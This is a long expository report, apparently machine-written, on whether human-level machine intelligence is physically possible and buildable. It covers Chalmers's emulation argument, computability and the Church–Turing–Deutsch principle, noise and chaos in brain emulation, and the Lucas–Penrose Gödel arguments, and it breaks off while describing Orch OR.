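# Whether human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle, and whether it would be copied from the brain, designed or evolved

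## What "human-level" and "possible in principle" mean

Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that matches people across virtually all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, using language, planning and learning new skills. The definition covers only what the machine does, so it leaves open whether the machine is conscious. Researchers have proposed three ways to build one: copying how the brain works, designing a system from engineering ideas, and running a process like natural selection on a computer. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether any of these could succeed, and the answer depends a good deal on what "human-level" and "could" mean.

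The mathematician Alan Turing gave the discussion its modern form. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it would design better ones. The philosopher David Chalmers writes in *The Singularity* (Chalmers (2010)) that Good expected such a machine by 2000. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote an essay in July 1976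 that survives in a later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec (1978)). He argued that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at what it does best, and that faster hardware might bring human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". Good's date and Moravec's both passed without the machines they described.

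*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in a computer file labelled JMC (apparently John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser), criticizes a related paper by Moravec. According to the note, the ideas then current in artificial intelligence might not suffice even with a billion times the processing power, but existing computers could reach human level if programmed well enough. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy's view that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

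### Four claims about possibility

Moravec and his critic agreed that a human-level machine could exist. They disagreed about what people still lacked in order to build one. At least four claims are in play in such disputes:

- A human-level machine is logically possible: its description contains no contradiction.
- It is physically possible: the laws of nature permit it, whether or not anyone could ever make it. "Possible in principle" has this meaning from here on.
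- It is buildable: people could make one with knowledge, money and time that they have or could obtain.
- It is likely by some date: people will probably have made one by then.

Each claim in this list implies the ones above it but not the ones below it. For example, a spacecraft that travels faster than light is logically possible, because it can be described without contradiction, but accepted physics rules it out.

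Moravec's analogy with flight shows how an argument can establish that something is physically possible without establishing that people can build it. Birds are heavier than air, so anyone who watched one fly in 1800 had conclusive evidence that the laws of nature permit heavier-than-air flight. This was much weaker evidence that people could build a flying machine, which depended above all on whether engineers could make an engine powerful enough for its weight. Moravec cites Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft as an example of how hard flight is without such an engine. People did eventually fly, but an observer in 1800 needed further premises to conclude that they would. Similarly, if the mind is wholly physical, the human brain proves that a physical thing can have human intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether people can build a machine that has it.

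Moravec drew the stronger conclusion that whatever evolution has produced cannot be impossibly hard to design. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe him and Chalmers as arguing that human-level AI is "not just possible but feasible within this century". To get from "possible" to "feasible", they need a premise about how difficult evolution's task was. If that premise is false, human-level AI could still be possible in principle.

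Predicting when human-level AI will arrive requires more than showing that it is possible. Chalmers argues that it will arrive "before long, absent defeaters". By "before long" he means within centuries, and a defeater is anything that stops people from using their capacities, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. His 2010 forecast was more cautious than Good's. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a probability somewhat above one half before 2100. He reasoned that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. If such a forecast fails, that is evidence against the forecaster's estimate of the difficulty, but it does not suggest that the laws of nature rule out human-level AI.

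### Definitions of human-level intelligence

Turing judged the machine by its performance, and most later definitions follow him. His game hides the competitors from the interrogator, so a machine is not penalised for its inability to "shine in beauty competitions". Chalmers defines AI as artificial intelligence "at least as intelligent as an average human", and stipulates that only behaviour and dispositions to behave count. This lets him set aside the dispute over whether a machine that behaves intelligently also understands anything.

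Chalmers's wording assumes that people and machines can be placed on a single scale. He concedes that critics may deny such a scale exists, and shows that his argument can use specific capacities instead, such as programming ability. Shulman and Bostrom avoid this problem by comparing performance in each domain. Their definition covers systems that match or exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This report uses a definition close to theirs.

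Forecasters need a definition that a panel could check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for a machine with human breadth. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses a much less demanding definition, roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

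A system could meet DeepMind's definition and still fall well short of the Institute's. For example, it might draft contracts better than the median adult, who has never drafted one, but worse than a good commercial lawyer. That would satisfy DeepMind's definition for this task but not the Institute's. The Institute's definition also includes a price cap, which has nothing to do with possibility in principle. A machine that met every performance condition at a hundred times the cost of human labour would prove that such machines can exist, but the Institute's forecasters would not count it as AGI.

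Each forecast date therefore applies only to the definition the forecaster used. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI in the demanding sense exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it comes after 2065. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, criticises the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus as too strict in one way and too loose in another. The definition requires robotics, which may be harder than remote office work, but omits the ability to pursue long projects or reach new scientific insights. A system might therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

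### Why the level is uneven

"Human-level" suggests a machine that reaches human ability in every field at about the same time. Shulman and Bostrom think this is unlikely, except perhaps for a close copy of a human brain, because software already outperforms people in many fields. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, and call such uneven capability profiles "jagged".

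The unevenness arises because brains and computers are good at different things for different reasons. People evolved to see, hear and move around. Moravec observed in the 1970s that these abilities, together with common sense, had proved the hardest to automate. A chess program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in 1977, and a system at MIT did symbolic calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in the field, while vision programs handled tasks such as deciding whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. Digital machines have advantages of their own. Genewein and colleagues point out that current language models can take in several books within seconds, and that engineers can copy a program together with everything it has learned.

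Machine abilities in 2026 are still uneven, though the strongest ones have changed. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, which is short compared with ordinary projects. If human level is defined across virtually all domains, a machine reaches it only when its weakest abilities do, and by then it will probably be far better than people at much else.

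Turing saw that the imitation game handles this badly. A machine that excels at arithmetic must hide its skill or give itself away, just as slowness and mistakes would give away a man pretending to be a machine. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too small. Turing accepted that a machine might fail the game because it thought in a way very different from a person's. He held that success would still be evidence of intelligence, even if failure proved little.

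### Neurons, simulation and emulation

A neuron is a cell that receives and transmits electrochemical signals, often as brief electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is a junction at which one neuron affects another. Its strength can change with activity, and such changes are part of how animals learn. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Shulman and Bostrom put a fruit fly at about 100,000 neurons, a honeybee at just under a million and a human at just under 100 billion. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons, in which software has detected 523 million synapses, more than four thousand per neuron.

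A connectome shows which cells connect but leaves out much of how they behave. To turn it into a working model, researchers must also decide how much of each cell to represent, and nobody yet knows how much detail is enough. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, the simplest neuron models need about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second (FLOPS) to simulate one cell in real time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, needs about 1.2 million. Dividing the cell into many compartments multiplies the number of operations by a further thousand to ten thousand.

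Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs, but need not reproduce the internal causes. An emulation produces those outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make up something plausible, because the diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

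Whether a model is an emulation depends on how it works, not on how accurate it is. Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for a model with the least biological structure needed to qualify, and stress that such a model may still predict the real brain poorly. Chalmers uses "emulation" more loosely, for a simulation of internal processes close enough to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. Human-level intelligence is a standard of performance, so it does not require emulation. The diary model falls short because it fails on unfamiliar questions. A system that coped with them would meet the standard even if it worked nothing like a brain.

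### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a procedure, such as long multiplication, that leads from an input to a result by definite steps. Turing explained the digital computer by comparing it to a human clerk who follows a book of rules and has unlimited paper. The computer has a store that holds both the data and the rules, a unit that carries out the individual operations, and a control that applies the rules in the right order.

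A Turing machine is a mathematical idealisation of such a device. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one at a time, according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can take any other Turing machine's table as part of its input and do whatever that machine would do. Real computers approximate the universal machine within the limits of their memory, so the choice of computer affects speed and capacity but not which algorithms can run. For the same reason, Turing thought the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming".

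Two claims with similar names connect these machines to the human mind, and the second is much stronger. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure. It doesn't address whether everything in the person's head follows such a procedure. The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is the claim that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, which would include brains. Genewein and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, and call it a widely accepted conjecture. Turing's argument from universality covered only machines that jump between distinct states. He remarked that strictly speaking no such machines exist, because everything moves continuously, and he did not count the mind among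 them even if it was wholly mechanical. The claim that a universal computer could simulate a brain therefore needs a further argument about physics.

### The three routes

The first route is reverse engineering the brain, which means working out how all or part of it functions so as to copy it or reuse its principles. Whole-brain emulation is the most literal version. Design from scratch starts from engineering ideas and does not copy the brain. Evolutionary search produces variants of a program or network, keeps those that score best on some test, and repeats this over many generations.

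Chalmers listed four possible routes to human-level machine intelligence: brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning. In direct programming, people write the intelligent program, perhaps with a database of knowledge about the world. In machine learning, they create an initial system and a learning algorithm, and the system becomes intelligent by learning from the right environment. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out the other three.

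This report counts training as a form of design. Engineers choose a network's architecture, meaning how its parts connect, and the objective its outputs should meet. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then computes how each adjustable number in the network affects the error and changes all the numbers to reduce it. This classification is disputable because nobody writes the resulting program line by line, and some arguments depend on whether training resembles evolution more than design.

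The routes can also be combined. Turing proposed to build a simple "child machine" and educate it, rather than program an adult mind, and he expected to try many such machines before finding a good one. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to correct it, while natural selection depends on useful mutations arising by chance.

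## The argument that a physical brain can be matched by a machine

If the brain is a physical object that works by physical laws, another physical object could presumably do what it does. Chalmers set this thought out in numbered steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to identify the step that fails. Chalmers calls it the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
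3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

As before, "AI" is judged by behaviour alone, and "before long" means within centuries.

### The support for each premise

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason why the brain would be an exception. The premise that the brain is a machine doesn't imply that anyone designed it or that it resembles a computer. Someone who believes that a nonphysical mind intervenes in the brain will reject the premise. Chalmers finds little evidence for such intervention, but he doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

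He supports the second premise with two arguments. In the first, which is theoretical, he claims that a simulation can follow microphysical processes, the behaviour of the smallest constituents of matter, as closely as one likes, and that simulating a machine's microphysics closely enough emulates the machine. The second extrapolates from the history of science. Researchers understand and simulate biological machines better than they used to, and he sees no limit to this progress. The theoretical claim, if true, applies to every machine, but it leaves open whether anyone will ever have a large enough computer or a detailed enough description of a brain. The extrapolation concerns what people will be able to do, but the progress it relies on could stop.

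Neither support requires a theory of intelligence. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected that people would need a complete psychology of their own minds to design a machine more intelligent than themselves. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers answered that brute-force physical emulation could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding. Researchers could then gain that understanding by experimenting on the emulation.

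The third premise is largely a matter of definition. An emulation in Chalmers's loose sense behaves approximately as the brain does, and he judges intelligence only by behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that such a system might lack a mind or any real understanding. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument doesn't depend on his being right about this.

The conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers divides these into motivational defeaters, where people don't want to build AI enough to do so, and situational ones, such as a nuclear war. If a defeater were anything that would prevent AI, the conclusion would be close to "there will be AI unless something prevents it", so he deliberately avoids that definition. But he admits that the boundary is blurred for resources. Suppose that an emulation needed more energy than any human civilisation could supply.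 If the shortage counts as a defeater, the argument survives but its conclusion is of little interest. It could also mean that people never had the capacity, which would make the second premise false.

### A weaker argument for possibility alone

Someone who wants to show only that human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle can use a shorter argument:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and its physical workings produce human-level performance.
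2. If the laws of nature permit a brain to produce this performance, they also permit an artificial system to produce it.
3. Therefore the laws of nature permit human-level machine intelligence.

This version keeps the claim that the brain is a machine and the decision to judge intelligence by behaviour. It drops the premise about human capacity, along with its time limit. It also drops the claim about simulating microphysics, since the artificial system need not be a computer. It doesn't need a clause about defeaters, because a war or a ban would not change what the laws of nature permit.

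The argument's second premise is new. The reason to accept it is that, as far as anyone knows, the way matter behaves under physical laws depends on how it is arranged, not on who or what arranged it. A molecule of vitamin C from a factory behaves exactly like one from an orange. Likewise, a system that people built with the same relevant organisation as a brain should behave as a brain does.

A critic could reply that only living tissue can have this organisation. The premise would then be true only of artificial systems made of living tissue, and "machine" would be a strange word for them. Chalmers remarks that biological reproduction is currently the standard way to create human-level intelligence, but people don't regard having a child as engineering. The weaker argument is therefore safest when "machine" means any physical device. Showing that an electronic computer could match the brain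 requires the further claim that a computer can reproduce what the brain does.

### From "physical" to "computable"

The Church–Turing thesis covers only calculation by a fixed procedure, but many writers have tried to derive this further claim from it. The evidence for the thesis is strong. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing each worked on definitions of calculation that looked different but turned out to cover exactly the same functions, and nobody has since found a counterexample to the thesis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out, however, this is evidence only about what people can calculate by following rules. A machine might have basic operations that no person could carry out, and the agreement between the definitions doesn't show whether such machines exist.

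No ordinary Turing machine can work out, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever, but an imaginary "accelerating" Turing machine could. It takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. It therefore completes infinitely many steps in two moments, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. To test a program, it writes 0 in an answer square and then runs the program step by step, changing the 0 to a 1 if the program stops. After two moments the square holds the right answer.

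The accelerating machine is not a counterexample to the Church–Turing thesis, since no clerk could work that way. But it could compute things that no Turing machine can, so the reason to think nobody will build one has to come from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* discusses a proposal to approach its power with a machine that builds a smaller and faster copy of itself, which builds another, and so on without end. Newtonian mechanics appears to allow this, but real matter consists of atoms, so the copies cannot keep shrinking.

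Inferring from the Church–Turing thesis that computers can reproduce mental processes is a common enough mistake that the philosopher Jack Copeland named it the "Church–Turing fallacy". In The Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a contributor to an encyclopedia describes being astonished to find a perfect example of the fallacy in the printed version of their entry on artificial intelligence.

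The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle would close the gap. It claims that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) defined a simulation as perfect if every possible experiment on it has the same probability of each result as the corresponding experiment on the original.

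Turing's machine does not meet this requirement if classical physics is true. A classical system varies continuously, so it has more possible states than a Turing machine has possible finite inputs. The machine can therefore only approximate the system in finer and finer steps. For this reason, Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that current knowledge of physics is consistent with the idea that it could simulate every real finite system perfectly.

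Deutsch presented the principle as an empirical claim and compared its status to that of the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because there are infinitely many programs and nobody could check that all of them fail to simulate a given system. But physicists would have to give it up if they came to accept a well-tested theory that contradicted it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith, who think human-level machine intelligence is impossible for other reasons, treat the principle as a conjecture about physics that might be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still an open empirical question whether the universe permits machines more powerful than Turing machines.

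The emulation argument requires a weaker claim than Deutsch's principle. The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested relaxing the principle's "perfectly" to "to any desired degree of approximation", which is close to what Chalmers assumes about microphysics. Nielsen would also let quantum computers count as computers. Conventional computers can in principle simulate anything that quantum computers can, but they are often too slow to simulate quantum processes in practice.

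Even the relaxed claim has not been established. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that how well a computer can approximate a physical process depends on the system's behaviour, how much people know about it, the numerical methods they use and the computing power they have. According to the encyclopedia, there is better support for a more modest claim, that a Turing machine can compute any function that people could use a physical device to compute. Every computer built so far fits this claim, and nobody has shown how to build an exception. But the claim covers only devices that people can set to a chosen problem and run again to check the answer. A brain may not be such a device, so the claim does not show that a computer can simulate a brain. The case for thinking that a computer can do so rests on the success of physics in describing other systems with equations that computers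 can solve approximately.

### Building with the brain's own processes

Even if some process in the brain does something that no computer can imitate, the brain would still be a physical system, and people might be able to build a device that uses the same process. Chalmers gives this reply to several critics, since his argument does not require AI to be computational. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm. If he is right, an artificial system could perhaps rely on them too.

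The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that people are more powerful than any Turing machine, that AI is limited to the Turing machine's level, and that a system at that level can never create one above it. Chalmers replied that if people are natural systems with such powers, then nature contains processes that supply them, and he sees no obvious reason why engineers could not exploit those processes. He pointed out that the mathematical limit on creation is narrower than Bringsjord supposed, because it applies only to what a program can produce from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A program that controlled laboratory equipment might issue computable instructions and still cause the equipment to assemble something that no Turing machine could imitate.

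Under this alternative, a matching machine is still possible in principle, but it is harder to build. If computation is enough, engineers can use any general-purpose computer and need only find the right program. If the brain depended on an unknown noncomputational process, they would first have to discover it, then learn to produce and control it outside living tissue. The timescale of centuries in Chalmers's second premise would then be harder to defend.

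### How close a copy must be

A copy of a brain will differ from the original in some respects, whatever it consists of. Random processes show why an exact match is too strict a requirement. Suppose someone records a 1 for each second in which at least one atom in a radioactive sample decays, and a 0 for every other second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if the decays are truly random and the record goes on forever, then with probability one no Turing machine could generate that sequence. But a computer with its own source of randomness could easily produce sequences with the same statistical pattern, and for most purposes one such sequence is as good as another.

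The brain is a similar case because it is warm and its molecules constantly jostle one another. This thermal noise makes the channels in a neuron's membrane open and close partly at random. A neuron close to firing may therefore fire on one occasion and not on another, even with the same inputs.

Small differences of this kind grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If the difference between two almost identical states doubles in time T, an initial difference d becomes d × 2^(t/T) after time t. If, for illustration, brain activity is chaotic and T is ten milliseconds, a simulation that begins with an error of one part in a trillion will be completely off course after about forty doublings, or 0.4 seconds. Making the starting description a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only about ten doublings, or a tenth of a second. Under these assumptions, no achievable precision would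 let the simulation follow the brain's exact history through a conversation.

If someone could restore the original brain to an earlier state and let it run again, with the same sights and sounds but different thermal noise, it too would soon diverge from its first run. The original brain would therefore fail any standard that required a copy to reproduce one exact history.

A more sensible target is the range of behaviour typical of that brain. In any situation, the brain has some probability of responding in each of the ways open to it, and a good emulation has roughly the same probabilities. If a woman is asked to name a city, for example, she might say Paris or Lima. An emulation of her brain has not made an error if it answers "Lima" when she answered "Paris", but it would be wrong if it could not name a city or often named one she had never heard of.

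Chalmers adopts a standard of this sort in his 2012 reply. The simulation should match the brain's essential components "to within something like the range of background noise or other ordinary fluctuations". It would then behave as the person might have in similar circumstances, though perhaps not exactly as the person would have. This standard is weaker than Deutsch's perfect simulation, which requires the probabilities to be identical.

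Noise also gives a reason to think that a copy of the brain can leave out much of the physical detail. People can remember a telephone number or finish a long sentence even though thermal noise constantly disturbs their neurons. If these abilities depended on the exact position of every molecule, the noise would destroy them.

But errors smaller than the noise can still matter if they all point the same way, because they add up over time, while random disturbances tend to cancel out. If each experience strengthened a model's synapses slightly too little, no single error might be detectable, but after years of simulated learning the emulation could have a noticeably worse memory than the person. Engineers also can't use the noise level to decide which processes to include. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected to Chalmers that neurons are not fixed components, because they adapt to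 new situations. He accepted that an emulation would have to reproduce this adaptation and the chemistry behind it, but replied that the extra detail makes the task bigger without changing its nature. He gave a similar answer to critics who stress the body and its surroundings, saying that engineers can give the system a robotic body or simulate an environment for it, though this takes more computation.

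A human-level machine could be a much looser copy than this suggests. It would have to perform as well as people do, but it would not need to share one particular person's memories, tastes or likely answers. An emulation with a different personality from the original might fail as a copy of that person and still be a human-level intelligence.

### Plotnitsky's objection

The philosopher and cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky disputed the theoretical support for the second premise. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, reports Plotnitsky's view that microphysical processes cannot be simulated arbitrarily closely, and that the emulation argument therefore gives no convincing reason to expect AI soon. Plotnitsky also argued that the brain may be too complex to emulate before long, and that an exact copy of a human being might require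 repeating the history of the universe.

Chalmers replied that an exact copy of the brain is unnecessary, and that he had allowed centuries for the work because the brain is so complex. He saw little reason to think that the processes behind intelligence are too complex to emulate in that time.

The reply answers the point about exact copies well. It deals less fully with the denial that simulation can be arbitrarily close, which contradicts a claim Chalmers used in 2010. If brain activity is chaotic, Plotnitsky is right in one sense, because no practical simulation could stay close to one brain's microscopic history for long. Chalmers can concede this, because his second premise requires only that people will be able to simulate the brain closely enough to reproduce its typical behaviour. He could replace "arbitrarily closely" with "to within ordinary fluctuations" and keep the rest of the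 argument. To defeat the revised version, Plotnitsky would have to show that the part of the brain's microphysics that cannot be simulated systematically affects how intelligently people behave. Even that would not refute the weaker argument for possibility, which makes no claim about simulation.

### Method, cost and date

If the brain is wholly physical, there is therefore a strong case that a machine could in principle match human intelligence. No known law of nature forbids such a machine. The case that a digital computer could do this is somewhat weaker, because it depends on a conjecture about which physical processes computers can approximate.

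Neither case supplies a method. Chalmers says that his arguments do not show how people will first achieve AI, and acknowledges that every approach had proved surprisingly difficult by 2010. He uses the simulation of a brain's microphysics to show that emulation is possible, but an actual project would have to find a simpler model that still captured what matters.

How much computation a simulation would need is also an open question. One that took a million years to reproduce a second of thought would satisfy the claim about approximation but would be useless as a thinking machine.

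In 2012, Chalmers thought it more than likely that researchers would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for anything else that matters to intelligence inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its environment. He called these figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science. They depend on how quickly neuroscience and computing advance, which cannot be inferred from the claim that the brain is a machine.

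## Objections that the brain does something no computer can do

Most people who expect human-level AI expect it to run on a digital computer. According to several well-known objections, the brain has something a computer must lack, though the objections differ on what that is. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort such objections into three levels, by whether they concern which outputs a system produces from which inputs, the algorithm it uses to produce them, or the physical material that runs the algorithm. Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI built from explicit rules, for example, concerns the algorithm. Campero and colleagues also grade each objection by its strength. On the mildest objections, computation alone does not determine consciousness, but a computer might still be conscious. On stronger ones, a computer is unlikely to have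 the right structure, and on the strongest, it never could.

The classification is about consciousness, but this report defines human-level intelligence by performance. An objection about inputs and outputs therefore bears directly on whether a machine could have human-level intelligence. An objection about algorithms or materials matters only if a different algorithm or material would prevent the machine from doing something people can do.

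### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

Campero and colleagues place the argument from Gödel's theorem at the level of inputs and outputs and give it the greatest force. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent formal system F that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula, called the Gödel sentence of F or G(F), that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in F". If F proved G(F), it could also check the proof and so prove that G(F) is provable, which is the negation of G(F). F would then be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F), which is what G(F) asserts, so G(F) is true.

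The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that this refuted the view that minds are machines. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, runs as follows:

1. Every machine is a concrete version of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. People can see that this formula is true.
4. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the human mind.

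In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect, Lucas (2003) explained that he wrote his original paper following Turing's 1950 article, to show that minds are not Turing machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if an argument of this kind succeeded, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

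Turing had already discussed a "mathematical objection" of this sort in 1950. He accepted that every machine has questions it cannot answer correctly, but pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect has no such limits. People often give wrong answers, so he thought they had little reason to feel superior when a machine did. He added that finding a question one machine gets wrong does not show that people are superior to all machines, since a cleverer machine might answer it.

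Later critics concentrated on the claim that people can see that the formula is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To assert G(F) itself, a person has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians are confident of this for ordinary arithmetic, but a system that captured all of someone's reasoning might be as complex as the brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sees no reason to believe that people could establish the consistency of such a system. Someone whose reasoning was F would then, like F, be able to prove the conditional but not G(F).

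Even if Lucas's argument were sound, it would show that machines have a limit without showing that they fall short of human level. The Gödel sentence of a large AI system would be a formula encoding the entire system, and no ordinary occupation requires judging such formulas. A machine that failed at this could still match people across virtually all cognitive tasks. To reach a stronger conclusion, a critic has to argue that seeing the truth of Gödel sentences depends on a faculty that people also use for other tasks.

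### Penrose's two arguments

Roger Penrose made that broader claim in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), arguing that mathematical understanding goes beyond computation and that conscious understanding in general probably does too. In the later book, he states the argument from Gödel's theorem more cautiously than Lucas did. He argues that no formal system can capture people's reasoning if they could know that the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Chalmers accepts this much, but it leaves open the possibility that people's reasoning follows a sound system whose soundness they cannot recognise.

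Penrose tried to rule this out by considering the system's parts. He argued that people could see that each axiom was true and would hardly rely on rules of inference they found dubious, so they could work out that the whole system was sound. Chalmers replies that the system need not have recognisable axioms and rules. It might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". A result by the logician William Craig guarantees that some system of axioms and rules accepts the same statements, or at least those statements and their logical consequences. But its rules might be about as complicated as the simulation, and nobody could check them by inspection.

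A neuroscientist might one day study her own brain and discover that the formal system F describes her reasoning. This wouldn't help Penrose, because her evidence would come from outside F. Gödel's theorem limits what F can prove from its own axioms and rules, and there is no contradiction in a system learning from outside evidence that it is consistent.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to inspect F. Chalmers considers it much stronger and says that most commentators missed it. In simplified form:

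1. Suppose that a mathematician knows that F captures her reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added statement that F captures her reasoning. Since this statement is true, she knows that F′ is sound as well.
4. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
6. But F′ now captures her reasoning, because it contains everything in F together with her knowledge about F. So she cannot know that the sentence is true, which is a contradiction.

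This shows only that she cannot know which formal system captures her reasoning. Chalmers thought even this would threaten AI, because it would rule out discovering empirically that the mind runs a particular program. But he concluded that the contradiction comes from assuming that she knows she is sound.

His proof, which the computer scientist Daryl McCullough suggested to him, does not assume that the reasoner is a computer. Write ⊢ A for "the reasoner can assert A with complete certainty", and B(A) for "the reasoner believes A". The proof makes four assumptions:

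- If ⊢ A, then ⊢ B(A). Someone who can assert A can also assert that she believes it.
- ⊢ (B(A) and B(A → C)) → B(C). She knows that she draws simple logical consequences.
- ⊢ B(A) → B(B(A)). She knows that she is aware of her own beliefs.
- ⊢ not B(false). She is certain that she does not believe a contradiction.

Ordinary arithmetic is enough to construct a sentence G such that ⊢ G ↔ not B(G). In effect, G is the sentence "I do not believe G". If the reasoner believed G, she would believe that she believed it. She would also believe that she did not, because that follows from G. She would then believe a contradiction, and she is certain that she never does. So she can assert that she does not believe G. This is equivalent to G, so she can also assert G and, by the first assumption, that she believes G, which contradicts her earlier assertion.

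Any reasoner who meets the four assumptions and can do arithmetic will reach this contradiction, whether or not her reasoning is computable. Penrose therefore cannot use a similar contradiction to show that human reasoning is uncomputable. He could reject one of the other assumptions, but Chalmers points out that Penrose's own argument implicitly relies on them. The most natural response is that people's reasoning may be sound, but they cannot be completely certain that it is. Working mathematicians can accept this, since they sometimes find mistakes in published proofs.

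### Quantum processes in microtubules

Penrose needed a physical process that no computer could simulate, and he looked for it in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states that exclude each other in everyday life, such as a particle being in two places. When someone measures the system, the superposition collapses and they find only one state. Penrose proposed that superpositions also collapse without measurement, after a time of about ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed arrangements of matter. He suggested that the outcome of such a collapse is neither determined by an algorithm nor simply random.

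The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that give cells their shape and serve as tracks for transporting materials. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, called orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, the proteins in a neuron's microtubules enter a shared superposition, and its collapse influences how the neuron fires.

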